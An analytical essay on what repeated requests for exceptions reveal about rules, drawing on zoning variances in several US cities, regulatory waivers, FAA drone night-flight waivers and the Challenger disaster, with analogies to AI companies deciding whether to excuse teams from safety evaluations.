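An owner who receives a variance no longer needs the code to change. Infranca and Farr argue that boards that grant many variances are effectively rezoning, so a city can keep growing without making the reforms it needs. Infranca told Brian Glaser that "everyone gets a variance instead of actually thinking about the underlying zoning".

Under this mechanism, routine grants relieve the pressure to amend the code, so a generous board should delay reform, whereas under the first mechanism it should bring reform closer. A strict board should lead frustrated developers to ask the city for a better code. Infranca is cautious about that possibility, because research suggests that developers have less power in city politics than scholars once assumed, and homeowners more. A strict board might just stop the building. Infranca leaves this as an open empirical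 question.

I expect the relief mechanism to be the stronger one in most cities because of who is left to ask for reform.

Applicants who get a variance stop pressing for changes to the code. Infranca points out that some developers and land use lawyers may even benefit from a complicated system, because it keeps out competitors and rewards people who know how to use it. These developers and lawyers also know best which rules the board routinely waives. Some of the owners who would gain most from a new code never come before the board, because they read the old one and gave up.

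Variances can also lead to a stricter code. Michael Manville and Taner Osman studied citizens' campaigns against growth in five Southern California cities. Infranca reports that they found officials' exceptions to often strict zoning, rather than permissive zoning, caused the campaigns. Residents who lose trust in a code may demand a tighter one, under which more owners will need exceptions.

A city can amend its code often without reforming it. The American Society of Planning Officials' *Amending the Zoning Ordinance* (1958) called periodic revision essential, but observed that most amendments were not comprehensive revisions proposed by planners after reconsidering the city's plan. The number of amendments would therefore be weak evidence of whether a city had dealt with the problems its variances revealed.

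### Boston since 1965

Boston has the longest record of relying heavily on variances and then reforming little. Its 1965 code tightened the test for granting them. From July 1965 to June 1966, owners filed 367 applications and withdrew 18 before a hearing. The board granted 283 of the remaining 349, or 81 per cent. About a tenth of the variances that Shapiro reviewed relaxed the new code's rules on off-street parking, so the revision probably created some new demand for variances.

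Some variances were so large that they resembled rezonings. In December 1966 the board let a children's hospital put shops, offices and a bank branch in an apartment district, at sites across two blocks. Planners at the Boston Redevelopment Authority had found no hardship in the properties and recommended refusal. One of them told Shapiro that a decision like this "makes our job futile", and estimated that the board disregarded the planners' recommendations about 60 per cent of the time.

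Infranca's *Zoning variances are out of control in Boston* quotes two zoning experts who wrote in 1979 that the variance had "all but replaced" the zoning amendment there. Only neighbourhood groups still seemed to use amendments, and they used them to downzone, or reduce what owners could build. If that was accurate, Boston was loosening its rules for individual lots while tightening them for whole districts, and the written code would have moved steadily further from what the city allowed in practice.

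By 2019, owners were filing about three times as many applications a year as they had in the first year of the 1965 code. Infranca concluded that "nothing has changed" in the four decades after 1979.

Soon afterwards, Boston's mayor, Michelle Wu, announced a comprehensive rewrite of the code after nearly 60 years, according to the planning news site Planetizen. She also overhauled the membership of the zoning board. If repeated variances led to the announcement, they took nearly 60 years to do so, which makes them a poor signal. The housing shortage is a likelier cause, since it has pushed many cities and states to reconsider their zoning whether or not they grant many variances.

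Boston's history fits the relief mechanism well but does not prove it, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the board had refused most applicants after 1965. The city might have rewritten its code in 1975, or it might just have built less.

### Denver's new test

Infranca gives Denver as an example of a city where greater awareness of variances prompted a reform. In October 2022 the city published a background report on its variance system. The city counted 125 variance cases before the Board of Adjustment in 2021, and 88 of them, or 70 per cent, sought relatively minor relief from setback requirements, mostly for properties with one or two homes. The board granted relief in 75 per cent of those 88 cases. The total was typical for Denver, which had about 120 applications in 2019 and 110 in 2020.

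City staff concluded that the criteria for variances were too rigid for the people who needed them and made the process slow and unpredictable. They recommended replacing the search for "unique circumstances" with criteria aimed at preventing a proposal's harmful effects. They also recommended changing the criteria for administrative adjustments, smaller departures that staff can approve without the board. Many staff worried that too much flexibility would weaken the city's "thoughtfully written" regulations, so the report urged that any new criteria be very clear.

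Denver then replaced its "Hardship" standard with a "Justifying Circumstances" standard, according to the Board of Adjustment's *Semi-Virtual Public Hearings* page. The code now lists six kinds of justifying circumstance, and an applicant must meet any one of them and some further criteria.

A Board of Adjustment (2025) case sheet shows the new test in use. An owner sought variances for a lot 30.54 feet wide with an area of 3,820 square feet, in a district that requires at least 50 feet and 5,500 square feet. The owner relied on unusual physical conditions and neighbourhood compatibility. The first ground is close to the old requirement of special conditions. The second is about whether the project suits its surroundings, which an owner with no hardship might be able to show.

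Denver is a weaker example than it first appears because the council was already trying to relax the definition of hardship in January 2022, nine months before the report, according to Denver Voice's *Denver City Council considers plan to reestablish a modern Board of Adjustment*. Councilwoman Robin Kniech argued that looser criteria could help preserve historic homes, many of which had little chance of complying with current zoning. The article also linked the change to the city's temporary safe-camping sites, which opponents had challenged before the board. On 22 February, Westword reported, the council voted unanimously to overhaul the board, which one member said the city had not updated since 1956. The count of setback cases probably shaped the new criteria, but the council had already decided to change something.

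Denver also changed the test for exceptions rather than the rule that owners wanted exceptions from. An owner whose extension stands too close to the boundary still has to apply, but the looser test gives them a better chance of qualifying honestly. The change partly brought the law into line with the board's existing practice. Sampson had found in the early 2000s that Denver's board, more than the others he studied, looked for accommodation and compromise instead of asking whether applicants met the legal standard. Boston tried to close the same gap between law and practice by tightening its test.

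Evidence about the results is still anecdotal. About a year after the criteria took effect, Infranca reported that they seemed to provide a clearer way to approve these requests. A later change in the number of cases would be hard to interpret, because an easier test should raise the grant rate and may attract owners who would not have applied under the old one. If the city wanted fewer setback cases, changing the setbacks was the more direct way to get them.

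### Philadelphia before and after 2012

Philadelphia did revise its zoning code. Its old system for granting variances had been generous and informal. Infranca retells a hearing at which a neighbour, who feared that a project would worsen a building's rodent problem, said she understood that variances were for hardships. David Auspitz, who chaired the zoning board in the 2000s, told her that she had bad information and should "just stick to rats".

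The city overhauled its code in 2012 and reviewed the results five years later in a report covering ten years of zoning applications and appeals. Variance applications fell after the overhaul, so the new code seems to have removed some of the need for them. But owners still applied for about 950 variances a year, and the board still granted most of them. The new code's special exceptions drew only about 85 applications a year, so variances remained the usual route.

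Most of the variance requests concerned how property could be used, which strongly suggested which rules to examine next, but the city did not conduct another review. Staff told Infranca that the report had taken a long time and that nobody had tried to produce a second one.

The next proposal for reform came in 2021, when the council president, Darrell Clarke, set out a plan to overhaul the board. He criticised it for granting variances without any showing of hardship and for paying too little attention to neighbours. The city had recently rewritten its code and measured the effect, but persistent variances still led to a demand for a stricter board and to complaints that the city had failed to update its zoning where demand for building was high.

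Philadelphia's figures suggest that revising a code can reduce the number of variance requests, but neither its figures nor Denver's show that the requests caused a revision.

### Kingsport's ten-year count

Hounshell (2024), an intern in the planning department of Kingsport, Tennessee, reviewed a decade of board minutes for *Report on the Last 10 Years of Zoning Variances* to find out whether the variance requests justified any change to the city's ordinance. The board approved 87.86 per cent of the 276 requests. Requests about front, rear and side yards made up 41 per cent of the total.

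Hounshell looked at how far owners asked to depart from the rules. For front yards, the average request was for 12.06 feet, and a quarter of the requests were for 5 feet or less. The main residential district required a front yard of 30 feet. If the city cut that to 25, owners making those smaller requests would no longer need a variance, and about a quarter of the front-yard requests would disappear. Hounshell calculated that this would reduce all appeals by 4 per cent. That was below the 5 per cent threshold for recommending an amendment, so Hounshell recommended leaving the rule alone.

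The same reasoning produced small numbers for other requirements.

| Requirement | Average relief requested | First quartile | Fall in all appeals if the city loosened the rule by the first quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front yard | 12.06 feet | 5 feet | 4% |
| Planting strip | 17.71 feet | 10 feet | 1.5% |
| Area of accessory structures | 674.2 square feet | 372 square feet | About 1% |

The size of the requests can show how far a rule is from what owners want, which a grant rate cannot. Hounshell usefully gave the number of hearings that each possible amendment would save, and excluded from most of the analysis one developer's 20 requests for small lots on a single site, which would otherwise have looked like a citywide trend. Four per cent of the total is ten or eleven requests in ten years, or about one a year. A city could reasonably decide that this was too few to justify amending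 its code.

However, no rule could have met the 5 per cent threshold. Loosening a rule by the first quartile removes a quarter of the requests about it, so those requests would have to make up at least 20 per cent of the total for the change to remove 5 per cent. Front yards, the most common subject, made up only about 16 per cent. A slightly larger reduction might have met the threshold, since removing a little under a third of the front-yard requests would have been enough. The conclusion that Kingsport needed no amendments depended heavily on the choice of the first quartile, and Hounshell gave no reason for setting the threshold at 5 per cent.

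Pooling the districts caused another problem. The average side-yard request was for 9.5 feet, more than the entire 8-foot side yard required in the main residential district, so many of these requests must have come from districts that required larger yards. Hounshell acknowledged the problem but thought that separate figures for each district would leave too few cases to analyse.

The minutes also contained patterns that an average could not show. Many of the requests for fewer parking spaces came from new Dollar General discount stores, all of which argued that their customers did not need so much parking. The city could have checked this claim by counting the cars outside existing stores. If the claim was right, a separate parking standard for small discount stores would have made these requests unnecessary. Hounshell recommended no change, because a reduction of six spaces, the first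 quartile, would have prevented few appeals.

Kingsport had already made a more imaginative change to its rule on accessory structures, such as garages and sheds. To accommodate larger properties, it replaced a fixed limit on floor area with a limit of 2 per cent of the property's land area. An analyst who considered only how much to raise the old limit would have missed this solution.

The most important omission is the purpose of the front yard. Hounshell cited the benefits of planting strips, which help manage rainwater and make a place more pleasant, as a reason to keep that rule, but there was no similar discussion of setbacks. A front setback might preserve light, keep a clear view for drivers at a junction or leave room to widen the road. If drivers need the full 30 feet to see round a corner, the city should keep the requirement even if half of all appeals are about front yards. If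 25 feet would serve every purpose equally well, the city should remove the extra five feet even if that saves only one hearing a year, because they burden everyone who builds in the district, including owners who complied without applying for a variance.

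## What a run of requests can and cannot prove

The number of Kingsport owners who wanted a smaller front yard could not show whether drivers needed the last five feet to see around a corner. Similarly, an AI developer whose teams keep asking to skip the same evaluation could not tell from the number of requests alone whether the evaluation is needed. Several quite different situations can produce the same requests, and they call for different responses.

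### Five explanations for recurring requests

The simplest explanation is that the rule is stricter than its purpose requires, and people ask to deviate because the extra strictness burdens them and benefits nobody. If so, requests should come from careful and careless people alike, and many applicants should be able to suggest another way to achieve the rule's purpose.

Lax approval procedures and standards can produce just as many requests. When the form takes an hour and the answer is nearly always yes, people ask even if they could follow the rule without much trouble. In Lexington, one grant for a filling station sign on an unusual site led to 21 more, mostly for ordinary sites. If lax approval is the cause, the requests should tend to give thin or copied reasons, and their number should fall once approval gets stricter.

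A sound rule can also attract requests for exemption because it is expensive to follow. Sprinklers in an old hotel may save lives and still cost the owner a great deal. Such owners are likely to have detailed evidence about cost and little about safety, and more of them are likely to ask when money is short. If the approval process is also lax, owners will routinely evade the rule.

Applicants may also differ from one another. *The FERC Adjustments Process* (1980), an article about the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, points out that rules attract policymakers because they are general, which is also what critics most dislike about them. Congress addressed this in the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978 with a procedure for adjusting most of the act's rules case by case. A hundred requests, each made for an unrelated reason, would suggest that such a procedure was working as intended.

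The US Department of Energy tried to separate individual problems from general ones in a scheme that made oil refiners share the burden of unequal production costs. According to a court opinion published by Justia, the department made rules to settle general questions and could adjust one refiner's obligations to prevent "special hardship, inequity, or unfair distribution of burdens". This separation is hard to maintain, as it was for zoning boards. Schuck's (1984) study of the department's exceptions process is titled *When the Exception Becomes the Rule*, and its subtitle refers to making energy policy through exceptions.

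Exceptions are too common for their mere existence to be a warning sign. In *Unrules*, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) used text analysis to compare how often US federal law uses words that impose obligations and words that lift them. By several conservative measures, they found about one word that lifts an obligation for every five or six words that impose one.

Finally, officials may keep a rule too strict on purpose, so that they have something to trade.

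| Explanation | Who asks | What applicants offer | What happens if the gate gets stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is stricter than its purpose needs | Most people under the rule | Cheaper ways to achieve the same purpose | Requests continue, with better evidence |
| The gate is lax | Anyone who knows how easy it is | Thin or copied reasons | Requests fall and most people comply |
| The rule is sound but costly | Those with the highest costs | Proof of cost, little about safety | Requests fall if applicants must show equal safety |
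| Applicants really differ | A scattered few | Reasons peculiar to each case | The unusual cases still qualify |
| Officials keep the rule for bargaining | Those with most to gain from a deal | Concessions unrelated to the rule | Officials lose leverage and may resist the change |

### Rules kept for bargaining

In *The Pretext Problem*, Manville (2021) describes a 22-storey building with 300 flats in Hollywood. Los Angeles had allowed the building less parking than it usually required, on condition that the developer preserve the façade of a Spaghetti Factory restaurant on the site. The developer found the restaurant too dilapidated to save, demolished it with the city's permission and rebuilt the façade. A neighbourhood association sued, and a judge declared the agreement void, which left the finished building without enough parking.

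The agreement required 300 parking spaces if the building lacked the façade, and fewer if it had it. A façade does not change how many people drive to a building, so Manville concludes that the parking rule had little to do with parking. The rule was valuable to the city because developers would provide things like the façade to avoid it.

Manville argues that a city that bargains in this way does best with rules that are "both onerous and (at least some of the time) unnecessary". Onerous rules give developers a reason to negotiate, and the city loses little by waiving unnecessary ones, so requests recur because the city wants them to. In Manville's account, the practice spread from the 1980s, when limits on property taxes left cities short of money and concern about the environment and historic buildings gave them more power over development.

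The Hollywood agreement shows that the city was willing to trade parking for a façade, but not why it had the parking rule. Officials could have adopted the rule in good faith and later found it useful in negotiations. Manville's other example is better evidence of motive. The California chapter of the American Planning Association was reluctant to support statewide parking reform, and Manville reports that its only argument for the parking requirements was that they gave cities leverage to obtain affordable housing.

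The same temptation exists outside zoning. Coglianese and colleagues cite work by the law professor Aaron Nielson on regulators who use the prospect of a waiver to extract concessions they may have no power to demand directly. Epstein (2011), in *Government by Waiver*, argues that people watch for government coercion but give too little attention to the power to grant exceptions. That power led to crime in Los Angeles, where, Manville writes, some developers who wanted extra height and density bribed at least one member of the city council.

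The conditions attached to a granted request can help identify this kind of bargaining. If a city reduces a parking requirement in return for free bus passes, the condition serves the same purpose as the rule, whereas a condition to preserve a building's façade does not. Similarly, a regulator that excused an AI developer from a safety evaluation in return for a promise to build a data centre locally would be trading the evaluation for an unrelated benefit.

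### Rose's defence of bargaining, and Infranca's reply

Carol Rose, a law professor, defended case-by-case bargaining in a 1983 article that Infranca discusses at length. Some courts had begun checking small zoning changes, including variances, against the city's existing plan. Rose thought they were relying on an outdated idea of planning. Plans do not always come from careful thought or wide participation, and planners had come to see planning as a continuing process rather than a picture of the finished city.

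An article in the magazine *Regulation* (2015) adds a practical objection to this kind of judicial review. Courts usually enforced plans only when doing so let neighbours stop new development, so the plans restrained builders much more than their opponents.

Rose proposed that courts treat small changes as settlements of local disputes and judge their fairness by whether the people affected could take part or move away. Rose took this idea from the economist Albert Hirschman's work on "voice" and "exit". On this view, a city that grants many variances may be governing itself well. Steele similarly thought that zoning rules are useful for starting local discussions. Trading parking for a façade could be a reasonable settlement if the neighbours had a proper say.

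Infranca doubts that they usually do. Katherine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer studied meetings about new developments in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns, and found that participants were more likely than the general public to be older, male, homeowners and longtime residents. Bargaining also favours neighbourhoods with influence. A study of New York City found that owners in wealthier neighbourhoods obtained variances more routinely.

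Infranca's other objection is that no single hearing covers the combined effects of many decisions. Refusing one small building hardly matters, but many refusals can leave a city short of housing, and the people who would have lived in those buildings are not at the hearings. Infranca would therefore let owners build more by right and give officials less discretion. Hills and Schleicher (2015) would move the bargaining to the city level, where a binding plan could settle what owners may build and rule out later deals over individual lots.

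Rose's case is strongest when the people who would bear the harm can attend the hearing. A neighbour who would lose light to a porch can object to it or accept a smaller one. Infranca has the better argument about housing supply, and Infranca's objection applies with more force to the severe risks that AI frameworks address. Those risks could fall on people anywhere, who cannot take part in the negotiation or move out of range.

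Even where Rose is right, the number of variances is a poor measure of whether the rules are too strict, because it would mostly reflect how often people found something to negotiate about.

### What a request reveals

A request is evidence about the burden a rule places on the applicant. Let C be the burden on a team of complying with the rule, A the burden of applying for relief, and p the chance of approval. If a refusal adds no further burden, the team gains on average by applying whenever p × C is greater than A, or equivalently when C is greater than A ÷ p.

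Suppose a request takes two days' work at a company and reviewers approve 90 per cent of requests. A team gains by asking whenever compliance would take more than about 2.2 days. If a request took ten days and reviewers approved 20 per cent, a team would gain only if compliance took more than 50 days. The company could therefore greatly change the number of requests by changing the form and the reviewers, while the rule stayed the same.

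This calculation leaves out the potential harm to other people. Yet that harm determines whether a requirement is miscalibrated, meaning that the company could loosen it without raising risk above the intended level. Two evaluations might each take three weeks and attract the same number of requests, even if one catches dangerous models and the other repeats an earlier test. The frequency of requests alone therefore cannot show that a requirement is miscalibrated.

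Requests can provide some evidence about risk when applicants bear part of it themselves. An owner who asks to skip flood-proofing may have to live in the house, and a company that releases a harmful product may face lawsuits. Their willingness to go ahead is evidence only about the part of the risk they expect to suffer. The text of a request can also contain good evidence about safety, but a reviewer has to read it to find out, because a count doesn't distinguish that request from one that complains only about the expense.

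Some legal tests make this problem worse because they are based only on cost. The Clean Air Act lets the US Environmental Protection Agency temporarily exempt small refineries from their renewable fuel obligations for "disproportionate economic hardship" (EPA, 2026). If the agency applied that test perfectly and granted 100 petitions, it would learn that 100 refineries were in difficulty, but not whether the fuel obligations were worth having.

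A cost test can also misjudge hardship. Coglianese and colleagues describe a 2018 hardship waiver for a refinery owned by the billionaire Carl Icahn, who had advised President Trump on regulation. The business that managed his company's refining assets reported nearly $147 million in profit for the first quarter of that year.

By contrast, US law lets the Secretary of Transportation grant an exemption from commercial vehicle safety rules only if the exemption would probably achieve a level of safety "equivalent to, or greater than" the level without it. If officials apply this test honestly, a long run of grants is evidence that other methods work as well as the rule. The same number of grants can be much stronger evidence under one test than under another.

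The record of requests is also one-sided. Coglianese and colleagues explain that people who seek relief from a rule tend to be better organised than people who would lose from it. A waiver may save one company millions while adding a small risk for each of many strangers, who may never hear of it. Companies have no reason to report that a rule protects people adequately, and the people it protects rarely know to do so.

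### A worked example with Bayes' rule

A hypothetical example shows how strong each kind of evidence is. An AI company requires every product team to complete an evaluation before releasing a model. Most teams ask to be excused, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the requests. The company then requires applicants to offer an equivalent safeguard, but the number of requests stays high.

Suppose for now that there are only two possible explanations. Either the requirement is too strict, or it is still needed and the gate is lax. The company at first considers them equally likely. For each new observation, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the odds that the requirement is too strict by the probability of that observation if the requirement is too strict, divided by its probability if the gate is lax.

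| Observation | Probability if the requirement is too strict | Probability if the gate is lax | Ratio | Chance that the requirement is too strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 50% |
| Most teams ask | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.17 | 54% |
| Reviewers grant 90 per cent | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 54% |
| Requests stay high when applicants must offer an equivalent safeguard | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 | 82% |

The three ratios multiply to about 4.67, so the final odds are 4.67 to 1, a probability of 82 per cent. Almost all the change comes from the last observation, which alone would have raised the company's estimate from 50 to 80 per cent. The large number of requests added very little and the grant rate added nothing, because both are about equally likely under either explanation.

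The calculation assumes that the observations are independent under each explanation, and it depends on the invented probabilities. The most important of these is 0.15, the chance that requests would stay high if the real problem were a lax gate. It is low because most teams asking for convenience should give up when they have to offer something in return. But if reviewers accepted any document with "equivalent safeguard" in the title, those teams would keep asking. Raising 0.15 to 0.4 to allow for this lowers the result from 82 to 64 per cent.

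Both explanations can also be true at once, which the calculation did not allow for. To include that possibility, the company could give equal chances to three cases: only the requirement is at fault, only the gate is, or both are. Suppose that when both are at fault the chance of most teams asking is 0.9, because teams have two reasons to ask, and that the other probabilities are the same as for an over-strict requirement. The probabilities are then 40 per cent for the requirement alone, 9 per cent for the gate alone and 51 per cent for both.

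Adding the cases together shows that the chance that the requirement is too strict has risen from 67 to 91 per cent, while the chance that the gate is lax has fallen only from 67 to 60 per cent. The company would have good reason to reconsider the evaluation, and it should still suspect its reviewers of being lax.

### Why harmless grants prove little about rare harms

A company might point out that it has excused 30 teams from the evaluation and nothing bad has happened. This is less reassuring the rarer the harm would be even without the evaluation.

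Let p now stand for the chance that any one grant leads to serious harm. If the grants are independent, the chance that none of n grants does so is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n grants without serious harm, the usual 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which that record would have only a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n for large n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

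For 30 grants the bound is about 10 per cent, so even with a clean record the harm rate could still be that high, which would be intolerable for the risks that AI frameworks address. If one grant in 100 caused a catastrophe, there would still be about a 74 per cent chance of seeing none in 30 grants. This method alone would need about 30,000 harmless grants to show that the rate was below one in 10,000.

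It is also optimistic to assume that the grants are independent. Thirty teams might release products built on the same model, protected by the same filters and not yet attacked by anyone skilled. If the 30 grants amounted to only five independent trials, the exact bound would be 45 per cent.

In 2010, for example, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and caused a huge oil spill. An official investigation quoted by Coglianese and colleagues found that it "had become routine" for the regulator to grant certain exemptions, most of which concerned testing blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal an out-of-control well. The regulator had approved exemptions for the project only days before the explosion, and Coglianese and colleagues conclude that exemptions appear to have contributed to it. Earlier exemptions that weren't followed by a blowout could not have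 shown that the practice was safe. NASA faced the same problem with waivers for the Space Shuttle.

The regulator reportedly granted nearly 1,700 waivers from key drilling safety requirements in the years after the post-spill reforms. Even if every waiver was independent and harmless, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of one disaster in about 570 waivers.

Harm can also take a long time to appear. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency exempted ships from certain water pollution rules because, as one of its officials later said, it thought this "was not an important area to deal with". Ships then discharged ballast water into the Great Lakes for decades and brought in zebra mussels, which clog pipes and cause millions of dollars of damage a year. Reviewers looking soon after 1973 could easily have concluded that the exemption was harmless.

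Engineering tests and experiments can provide evidence about risk much faster than waiting for accidents, and a clean record is a weak substitute for them. A company therefore does not have to wait for 30,000 grants before it loosens a rule.

### Tests that separate the explanations

Six kinds of evidence can help a reviewer tell the explanations apart. Applicants can manipulate all six, and so can officials who want a particular answer.

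The spread of requests across applicants is the easiest feature to check. If most teams under a rule request deviations, including teams with good safety records, a few unusual cases cannot explain the pattern. Spread is less useful for distinguishing an overly strict rule from a lax approval process, since everyone may have learned that approval is easy to get. A narrow spread does not show that the rule is sound, either. *How Agencies Should Use Waivers and Exemptions* (Nielson and Nou, 2018) warns that insiders may have better access to waivers than newcomers do, so outsiders with the same problem may never ask. A trade association can make the spread look wide by helping its members file the same request, and one company can do so by dividing a project into several applications. Reviewers should count independent applicants as well as applications.

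Offers of equivalent safeguards are more informative, as the worked example showed, because the applicant has to address the risk to others. But if a rule demands more safety than its purpose needs, an applicant who has to match the rule exactly may find the alternative just as burdensome and give up. Requests would then fall, making an over-strict rule look sound. Reviewers should instead compare the alternative with the level of risk the rule was meant to achieve, which they can do only if somebody has stated that level.

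Applicants can game this test by offering something they already planned to do. An AI team might offer to monitor its product after release when the company already monitors every product. The reviewer should ask what the team would add if it received the waiver, and have someone outside the team test whether the addition works.

Specific reasons help when somebody can verify them. If ten teams independently report that an evaluation fails on the same type of file, the evaluation is probably defective, but very little follows from ten teams calling the deadline "impracticable". Applicants also learn which reasons succeed, and consultants or chatbots can easily supply convincing detail, so checking the facts in a random sample of requests is more useful than asking for longer explanations.

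When requests cluster near deadlines, time pressure is probably driving many of them, since a team that knows a requirement is pointless can say so when it plans the project. This is fairly weak evidence, because an honest team may discover a real problem late, and a bad rule may only cause trouble when the deadline arrives. Teams can also obscure the pattern by filing early requests as a precaution. It helps to compare the date of each request with the date when the team first knew it would miss the requirement.

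The company can test whether teams need the deviations they request by requiring better evidence or an added safeguard before approval, then seeing whether the requests continue. If requests fall and the teams comply with the rule, many of the earlier requests were probably for convenience. But requests could also fall because teams have begun to break the rule quietly or have cancelled useful projects. The company therefore has to track compliance, violations and cancelled projects along with requests.

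Teams that expect a stricter gate can rush their requests in beforehand, or wait for the company to relax the gate again. If the company introduced the stricter gate for some randomly chosen teams first, it would have a fair comparison and could notice these tactics more easily.

Measured risk after grants is the most direct evidence, but the hardest to obtain. Disasters are too rare to count, so reviewers need to measure something more common that tends to precede them, such as dangerous requests that get past an AI model's filters. They also need a comparison. Coglianese and colleagues report that 70 per cent of recalls of high-risk medical devices from 2005 to 2009 involved products that had gone through a shortened US approval process. But most high-risk devices avoid full review, and if 70 per cent or more of them took the shortened route, the recall figure would not show that those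 devices were more dangerous than the rest.

A good record among excused applicants also does not show that everyone could do without the rule, because careful reviewers grant relief to the applicants who seem safest. If a company excused its ten most experienced teams from a rule and saw no problems, it would still know little about how its newest team would manage without it.

Whoever takes the measurements can also choose favourable conditions. Coglianese and colleagues write that under old US rules on coal dust, mining companies could apparently take some of their samples on days when low production made the air cleaner. The regulator later required sampling when a mine was operating at 80 per cent of production or more. An AI developer could get similarly flattering results by measuring misuse during a quiet week, or by testing its filters only against attacks it already knew how to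 block.

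## Repeated waivers in drone regulation and the Space Shuttle programme

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA each repeatedly waived one of their own safety restrictions, with opposite results. The FAA banned small drones from flying at night in 2016, waived the ban for thousands of operators, and replaced it in 2021 with a rule that lets trained pilots fly lit drones after dark. NASA restricted launches of the Space Shuttle in July 1985 because of damage to the seals in its booster rockets, then waived the restriction for six launches in a row. On the next launch, in January 1986, a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

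### The ban on night flight

Part 107, the FAA's rules for drones weighing less than 55 pounds, took effect in August 2016. It required pilots to keep their drones in sight and banned flights at night. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2019), which proposed lifting the night ban, explains the reasoning behind it. In the dark, a pilot has trouble judging how far away a small drone is and how it is moving relative to other aircraft. Someone who stares at a single light may also see it drift when it is still, an illusion called autokinesis. The FAA thought these problems could lead to collisions, but it planned to allow more types of flight as it gained experience.

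The FAA could grant an operator a waiver if it found that the flight would be safe under the waiver's terms. Unlike applicants for a zoning variance or a small refinery's exemption from fuel obligations, operators did not have to show hardship, so a grant was a judgement about safety.

By the end of 2017 the FAA had received 4,837 requests to fly at night, far more than for any other type of waiver. It had granted 1,233 and refused 2,256, mostly because applicants had left out necessary information. It thus granted about 35 per cent of the requests it decided, a rate well below that of most zoning boards. Operators kept applying despite the refusals. The FAA's final rule, *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021), put the number of night waivers at over 4,000.

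Successful applicants also had to explain how they would control the risk, so the persistent demand suggested the night ban was too strict. The University of California's *Chapter 13 Waiver for Operations at Night* reproduces one set of answers. Crews would spend 30 minutes in the dark beforehand so their eyes could adjust. A drone with weak navigation lights would stay within a horizontal distance of 50 feet from the pilot. If both the pilot and the observer lost sight of it, the pilot would command it to land immediately.

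### How waiver conditions became the rule

When the FAA reviewed its waivers, it concluded that lighting and the pilot's knowledge mattered most for safety at night. It made these the two conditions of the new rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). The University of California's 2018 waiver shows which conditions the FAA kept and which it dropped.

| Term of the university's waiver | 2021 night rule |
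|---|---|
| Anti-collision light visible for 3 statute miles | Kept, with a flash rate sufficient to avoid a collision |
| Pilot trained to deal with visual illusions and the limits of night vision | Kept, as a knowledge test or online training |
| At least one visual observer with the same training | Dropped |
| Site lit well enough to see people and obstacles, or inspected in daylight | Dropped as a separate condition |
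| Lists of pilots and aircraft open to FAA inspection | Dropped as a separate condition |

The FAA took the lighting condition from its rules for ultralight aircraft and, in 2016, applied it to drones flying at twilight. The waivers later extended it to full darkness, and the 2021 rule made it a general requirement for night flights. The waivers gave the FAA several years of experience with a safeguard it already understood.

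The FAA also used the waivers to decide what to leave out of the rule. Some commenters wanted the rule to specify the colour of the light. The FAA refused, partly because none of its 4,000 waivers had specified one and many operators had managed with white lights. DJI, a drone manufacturer, had pointed out that lighting requirements different from those in the waivers would force companies to design new equipment for no apparent benefit.

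Dropping the observer is harder to justify from the waiver record. According to the drone lawyer's commentary at Rupprecht Law, every night waiver had required one, so the record covered only flights with a second trained person watching the sky. The new rule let pilots fly alone. The FAA reasoned that its other requirements, including the duty to keep the drone in sight, were enough. That may be correct, but the waiver flights could not test it. The rule also opened night flight to anyone who completed the training, while waiver holders had first had to write a convincing application.

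Groups whose members fly low objected. Two air ambulance associations pointed out that night flights made up 36 per cent of helicopter medical flights between 1998 and 2017 but 49 per cent of the accidents. The FAA replied that drones had to stay below 400 feet, where few other aircraft fly at night, and had to give way to all of them. The crop-dusting industry cited a 2015 test in Colorado in which pilots struggled to spot a drone while they worked. The FAA replied that the test had involved only four pilots and took place in daylight. Its own proposal had relied partly on a trial by a single railway company, in which a drone pilot and the pilot of a crewed aircraft saw each other more easily at night because of the lights.

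### The drone safety record

The FAA stated in its 2019 proposal that it had received no reports of accidents under a night waiver. By the rule of three, 1,233 waivers without an accident would be consistent with a rate as high as about one accident in 400 waivers. The risk per flight was probably much lower, since one waiver could cover many flights.

The larger weakness is that the record depended on operators reporting their own accidents. They had to report injuries and damage to other people's property above $500, but a near miss with a helicopter could go unrecorded. The Department of Transportation's inspector general audited the waiver system shortly before the FAA published its proposal. The audit, *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018), found that few operators had been inspected and that the FAA had no assurance that they were following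 their waivers' terms. The auditors also thought the agency was missing chances to gather information that could shape later rules.

This outside account is less favourable than the FAA's own, which matters because most of what is known about the change comes from the FAA. The agency had an interest in presenting the change favourably, since it counted the time it would save on processing waivers among the new rule's benefits. It also made its case before anyone had flown under the rule. The change was probably still reasonable, because the main hazard was well understood, the two retained safeguards addressed it directly, and a typical failure would involve one small drone. But the number of waivers makes the evidence for the change look stronger than it was.

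The new rule took effect on 21 April 2021, and the remaining night waivers ended on 17 May. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), ACUS's official advice to US agencies, suggests that agencies consider this kind of revision after granting many similar waivers. Operators can still request a waiver to fly at night without the required light. Rupprecht's examples are racing drones with nowhere to mount one and police who do not want a suspect to see them coming. These waivers now deal with unusual cases, as variances were meant to.

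### Flight beyond the pilot's sight

The FAA is now trying to make a similar change for drones that fly beyond the pilot's visual line of sight, as delivery drones must. It had approved over 1,000 waivers for such flights by December 2025, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* gives a figure of 26,870 approvals in 2023, up from 1,229 in 2020, but that count also includes exemptions and air carrier certificates.

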